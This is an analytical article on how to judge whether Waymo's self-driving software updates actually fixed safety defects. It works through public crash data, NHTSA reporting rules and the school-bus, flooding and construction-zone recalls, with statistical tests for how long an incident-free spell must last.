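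Two counts on Waymo's website allow a rough comparison over time. An example in the site's explanations uses 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, and the latest total is about 80 in 271.3 million. If both counts use the same definition, the rate fell from 0.48 per million miles in the first 71.1 million miles to 0.23 in the next 200 million. A fall this large would rarely happen by chance (p is about 0.002). The human benchmark, which is adjusted for where the cars drive, fell by only about 3%, so a move to safer streets explains little of the drop.

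The software probably improved over that time, though new vehicles or different operating hours may have contributed. But the cars ran many releases during those 200 million miles, and the totals don't show which ones helped or whether any made the driving worse.

A comparison group strengthens the before-and-after design. If one city receives the update a month later than another, the analyst can subtract the change in the later city from the change in the earlier one. This works if both cities would have followed the same trend without the update.

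### Running the candidate silently

A company can also run the candidate on the car's computer while the incumbent drives, a method often called shadow mode. The candidate receives the same sensor data and plans a path at each moment, but its plans never reach the steering or brakes. Engineers record where the two versions disagree. The method puts nobody at risk, and both versions face the same traffic. But it is an open-loop test, so engineers can't see how other drivers would have reacted to the candidate or whether its small errors would have built up.

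The method also favours the candidate when engineers look only at crashes. The incumbent was driving in every recorded crash, so the record can include crashes the candidate might have avoided but none that it would have caused. In the cyclist example, the silent candidate might plan to wait in 15 of the incumbent's 20 failures, but also plan to cut across 10 other cyclists for whom the incumbent waited. Engineers have to find both kinds of disagreement, then replay them in closed-loop simulation to estimate what would have happened.

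Silent running is better suited to measuring excess caution. If the candidate plans to stop where the incumbent drove through safely with plenty of room, the stop was probably unnecessary. Such disagreements are common enough to count within days, although the count can't show how long the car would have stayed stopped.

### What the federal crash reports allow

The main public source on individual ADS crashes in the United States is the Standing General Order, which has required companies to report them to NHTSA since 2021. The agency expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year (*Supporting Statements Part A*, 2026) and uses them to find possible safety defects. In May 2026, after receiving 14 public comments, it decided to keep the order unchanged.

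Companies have to state a version. From 2023, the form had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions, as NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* explains. The 2025 form has a single field, "Automation Feature Version", which calls for a trade name or other designator, so an entry need not identify a particular release. A company can also claim that the entry is confidential, and the public file then shows only that NHTSA has withheld it.

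NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to submit the number of vehicles they operate or the distance those vehicles travel. NHTSA can read the confidential version entries, but without the miles driven by each version, it can't calculate a crash rate for a release from the crash reports alone. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, has said that the present system isn't good enough for monitoring a large-scale expansion.

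Waymo publishes more than the order requires, including its mileage by location and the day of each crash, whereas the federal file gives only the month. An outsider who knew when a release reached the cars could use Waymo's data to compare crashes before and after it. During a staged rollout, however, two versions are on the road at once, and neither Waymo's data nor the federal file shows which cars had which version. Waymo's comparisons and Jang's study divide crashes by features such as city and crash type, not by software version.

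The reports have other weaknesses that affect comparisons. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the ADS vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight, so a fix that helped cars restart after a bump would lead to fewer tows and make crashes seem less severe. Operators also write the crash descriptions, which often omit important facts. In 46% of the crashes where another field named a police agency, the description didn't mention the police and contained too little evidence for Jang's language model to class the crash as reportable.

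If companies disclosed the version, analysts could compare releases by their mix of crashes without knowing the mileage. One method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses the number of times a car is hit from behind as a measure of how much it drives. Jang used this method to obtain the ratio of one to eight in rear-end crashes. The method would be misleading if a release made the car brake more abruptly. Other drivers would hit the car from behind more often, those crashes would be counted as extra driving, and the new version would appear less likely to hit the car ahead.

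## Recalls in which the fix itself came into question

Crash records rarely show which software release a car was running. Recall reports are more useful for judging a single change, because the company has to describe the defect, list the events that revealed it and date the remedy. In three of Waymo's recalls since late 2025, involving school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, the cars had similar problems again after the company acted.

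### How a software release made cars pass school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus). In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as obstructing the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it on to clear the way.

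This was a regression, because the older features produced this behaviour only after the predictions changed. As with the self-defeating improvements described at the start, a change to one component made another perform worse, although Waymo has not said whether the new predictions were more accurate. The features were also meant to keep the vehicle from being held up, and here they overrode a legally required stop.

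Waymo has not published the tests that the August release passed. The car behaved correctly at first, so a test could easily have missed this fault. A simulation that ended once the car had stopped would have counted as a pass.

### From the first event to the recall

The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past the stop arm. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. An incident in Atlanta on the same day, possibly the same one, was reported in the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car coming out of a side street, stopping, and then driving around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

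In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate of these events and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee, which reviews problems on the road, ordered a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo released the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls successful validation. By then the fleet had driven roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks since the first known event.

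On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to file one, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company did so on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the November software update, so it involved no new software. The Austin school district therefore counted the same fix twice when it complained of violations "even after the November software update and December software recall".

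After the update, the software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. The same release contained other improvements to driving around school buses, so even a clear fall in violations would not show which change caused it. Waymo could find out by replaying the September encounters in simulation with only the priorities changed. It would also have to check that cars don't now stay in front of an ambulance because a school bus is nearby, since the recall report has no figures on that.

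### Violations during and after the rollout

Most of the public evidence comes from Austin, where all 519 school buses have cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a contractor filters the footage, school police decide whether the law was broken, and the vehicle's owner gets a citation by mail.

On 5 November Waymo told the school district that its updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). But 5 November was the first day of the rollout, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software. Waymo knows which version each car was running but has not published that information.

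The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Waymo refused and that by 1 December it had received its 20th Austin citation of the school year. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the total to 24.

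The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes the December 19 video, in which a car slows but doesn't fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it. Waymo said at the time that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

These violations probably did not all have the same cause. By the time of the recall, Austin had counted 20 and Atlanta six, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August release. At least 14 of the 26 had a different cause, or Waymo had not traced them to the release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) dates Atlanta's cases from May, and Austin's count starts in August, while the faulty release was not widespread until mid-September. So the cars were probably passing some stopped school buses before the regression, and a fix aimed only at the regression would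 not correct those failures.

### The wrong answer of 12 January

The best-documented later incident appears to have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't order changes, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car, and nobody was hurt.

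According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car stopped as it should have and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. A change in the software's priorities could not have prevented that, so this violation is not evidence that the hotfix failed. The service still failed, because the car needed a person's help with something it should ideally have recognised by itself, and nothing stopped it from acting on the wrong answer. Waymo described its December session with the Austin buses as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its engineers were also working on recognition.

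Mistakes by remote workers can still cause violations after engineers have repaired the software. Suppose the cars send remote workers queries about 100 school buses a week, and the workers wrongly answer "No" for 1% of them. That causes one violation a week, even if the original fault never recurs. A simulation that assumes the workers are always right would miss these violations. A fix that makes the cars send more queries could increase them, so testers have to include human mistakes at a realistic rate.

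### How long a quiet spell would have to last

The 12 citations linked to the defect fall between 25 September and 14 November, a little over seven weeks, or about 1.65 a week. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of two weeks without another would be

e^(−1.65 × 2) = 0.037.

About 1.8 weeks without a citation would be enough to reject "no change" with 95% confidence, using the zero-failure bound. Allowing for the uncertainty in the old rate, which comes from only 12 citations, raises the requirement to 2.1 weeks. Counting from the wide deployment in mid-September to the end of the rollout gives a lower rate, 1.33 citations a week, and a requirement of 2.25 weeks. Roughly two weeks is therefore a reasonable requirement, much less than the years needed for fatal crashes.

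The calculation is valid only if cars encounter as many stopped school buses after the fix as before. But the two weeks after 17 November included Thanksgiving, which left at most seven school days before 1 December. At the old rate, the chance of no citation in seven school days is about 10%, too high to rule out an unchanged defect. School days are therefore a better measure of exposure than calendar weeks, and encounters with stopped buses would be better still. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as putting these encounters at "thousands" a week across the country. A precise count for each city would make it possible to calculate a failure rate per encounter.

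Detection also has to stay the same. A violation will seldom lead to a citation if the bus has no camera. When there is a camera, the footage goes through two reviews before a letter is sent, so two weeks without a citation may only mean that the paperwork is late. An analyst should use the date of each violation and wait until the reviews have caught up.

Finally, the 12 citations cover one cause, so later violations have to be sorted by cause before anyone compares the two periods. Without that information, the only available comparison is between all of Austin's violations before and after. The district counted 19 in the roughly 13 weeks from the start of school to its letter of 20 November. It counted five more by 12 January, and the NTSB mentions another on 14 January, which makes six in about five school weeks. The rate fell from 1.5 a week to 1.2, but the 95% interval for the ratio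 runs from about 0.3 to 2.1. Violations could have dropped by 70% or doubled. (Counts also differ slightly between sources. Blad gives 23 for late January.)

These figures show that the update did not solve the whole problem, but they can't show whether performance had materially improved, as Waymo claimed.

### The query into the remedy

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing. Investigators will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding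 that the fix failed.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The incident rate could have fallen even if most incidents came after the fix, because the period after it was longer and the fleet was growing. In an invented example with 20 incidents in the 10 school weeks before the fix and 25 in the 30 school weeks after it, most incidents come after the fix, but the weekly rate falls by 58%. If the cars also drove twice as many miles a week after the fix, the rate per mile would fall by 79%.

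But Waymo's reply makes this reading harder to defend for the first few months. If incidents stopped when citations did, the later ones all happened between mid-November and March. Excluding holidays, that is 12 to 16 school weeks, about as long as the period from the start of the school year to the remedy. If most incidents happened in those later weeks, the number per week barely fell, if at all, though the rate per mile may have fallen as the fleet grew. This is an inference from two incomplete statements, and some incidents may have happened after citations stopped.

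The absence of citations since March is much stronger evidence that something improved. At the old rate of 1.65 a week, Waymo would have received about 33 citations for the original defect alone in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. Since it received none, the rate is probably below 0.15 a week, a reduction of at least 91%. This estimate assumes that both districts kept reviewing footage and issuing citations as before. Waymo also drove less for part of that time, because it suspended service in Texas and Georgia in May over flooding.

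Both sides can therefore be right. The November update may have removed the regression but left other causes, which later changes to the software or to remote assistance reduced. Or it may have fixed the regression only partly. The public can't tell which explanation is correct, but NHTSA can if Waymo gives it the cause and software version for each incident.

Waymo has also defended the fix by comparing its cars with people. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that performance after the November update had reached "a level better than human drivers". Human drivers do pass school buses very often. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to all vehicles, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of them. But comparing the rates would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met. An assistant police chief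 in Austin compared repeat violations instead, noting that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. This is hardly fair to a fleet, which meets far more buses than any one driver. Still, a fleet differs from a person, who may drive differently after a ticket, because a fault in shared software remains in every car until engineers remove it.

In any case, a car can be better than human drivers and still have the defect that the fix was supposed to remove.

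### Restricting the cars on flooded roads

In the school-bus case, Waymo kept its cars on the road while it developed and installed the fix. It acted differently in 2026, when a car drove into floodwater. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a single event on 20 April, on a road with a 40 mph limit. The empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it.

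Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report. One event was enough to justify the restriction, without waiting for statistically significant evidence, because the danger was obvious and the restriction was quick to apply.

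The restriction did not keep every car out of floodwater. In May, online videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company suspended service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The earlier restriction covered faster roads, so it may not have applied to the streets in Atlanta. Or it may have applied but failed, because it relied on predicting where water would collect. Restrictions therefore need testing too, and Waymo could test one like this against past storms by counting how many flooded roads and how many dry roads it would have closed to the cars.

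While a restriction works, the record contains little evidence about the underlying fault. If the cars never encounter deep water, a month without flooded cars is no evidence of how the controller handles it. The company has to test this in simulation or on a closed course before it lifts the restriction.

### The construction-zone fix and the closed lanes

Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had added measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under active construction.

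The first measures had evidently not covered this second way of entering a construction zone. The software had failed to recognise the zone in some cases and had prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway in others. The second fault resembles the school-bus one, because in both a rule that is sensible elsewhere overrode one that should have come first.

Waymo again restricted freeway driving, and its Safety Board asked for more information before deciding on 8 June to issue a recall. The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the remedy on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

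In the autumn, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying that the latest incidents had happened after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide and on 19 November filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, for which it did not yet have a remedy.

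Whether the June and November recalls concern the same defect depends on how broadly "defect" is defined. The June recall concerned freeway construction zones and named two faults. The November recall concerns closed freeway lanes, which a car may enter in "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Lanes can be closed for reasons other than construction. The November recall also covers the sixth generation of Waymo's system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Nothing published so far shows that the same fault caused both sets of incidents.

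One of the cases that led to California's ban involved three cars entering an active construction closure on US Route 101, which the June remedy was meant to prevent. The remedy was therefore not sufficient there, whether because an old fault had survived or because a new one had appeared. In the other case, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, a situation that even a good construction-zone fix might not have covered.

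The 13 entries into closed lanes in the spring happened on only three days, because several cars entered on the same day, probably at the same closures. If analysts treat them as 13 independent events in 38 days, about nine days without an entry would be evidence that the rate had fallen. If they count each of the three days as one event, they need 38 days without an entry. The autumn incidents listed in the recall begin on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. If there were none in between, the June fix would have passed either test easily before the cars entered closed lanes another 11 times in 40 days.

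A later software release might have undone part of the fix, or the cars might have begun to meet more or different closures. Waymo might also have counted only incidents from October onwards. A long period without incidents is evidence about the software and roads of that period, and both can change.

Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways for its next remedy, with trained specialists behind the wheel. The number of closures the cars meet would measure exposure better than miles. By the zero-failure bound, handling 60 independent closures correctly would show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than 5% of closures, and handling 300 correctly would show that they enter fewer than 1%. The closures should vary in how they are marked, because the change from ramp signs to cones was enough to make the first measures fail.

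| Recall | Events listed | First response | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 12 citations | Software update, with cars still in service | More violations, then a query into the remedy |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 1 | Restriction the same day | Two cars stopped in floodwater, service suspended in six cities |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 13 entries | Freeway restrictions, then a software update | 11 closed-lane incidents from October |
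| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 11 incidents | Freeway service stopped | Remedy still in development |

### Fixes that leave no record

These cases are a biased sample, because a fix attracts attention when something goes wrong afterwards, so they don't show that Waymo's fixes usually fail. An update that works produces no new incidents for a journalist to report or a regulator to investigate. If the company never classed the old fault as a safety defect, there may be no public record of the fix at all.

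An earlier recall left little evidence of whether its fix worked. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that Waymo cars had at least seven slow collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. New software reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, and Waymo filed the recall the following May. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*, the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but the article gives no rates from before and after. The fix may have worked very well, but the lack of a later dispute is weak evidence that it did, since slow collisions with gates attract less attention than cars passing school buses.

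The number of failed fixes means little without the total number of fixes. If one company releases 200 fixes in a year and another releases 20, and four from each fail in public, the first company's failure rate is 2% and the second's is 20%. Failures are also more likely to be detected in some places than in others. Austin's cameras recorded violations that would have gone unseen in a city without them, so a company that operates there will seem to have a worse problem with school buses.

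Recall cases also can't show how many harmful changes the company's tests stopped, because those changes never reached the road. They don't show which good changes were wrongly rejected, either. If Waymo had discarded a good fix for construction zones in May because a small test showed no improvement, that decision would probably not appear in the recall report.

A single well-documented case can still prove that a particular kind of failure got through. The August 2025 release reached the public with a regression, whatever tests it had passed, and the cause is specific enough to suggest a better test. Scenarios with a stopped school bus should continue until the bus drives away, and engineers should run them after any change to the prediction software, even one unrelated to buses. That test would probably have exposed the fault, but it is much easier to think of now than it was then. Nobody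 can tell from the recall how many other tests would have seemed equally worthwhile beforehand.

To estimate how often its fixes fail, a company would have to list every fix when it is released, state the expected effect, and follow each one over the same amount of exposure. Waymo probably has most of the data for this. NHTSA could ask for such a list for recall remedies alone, which would at least include those that worked.
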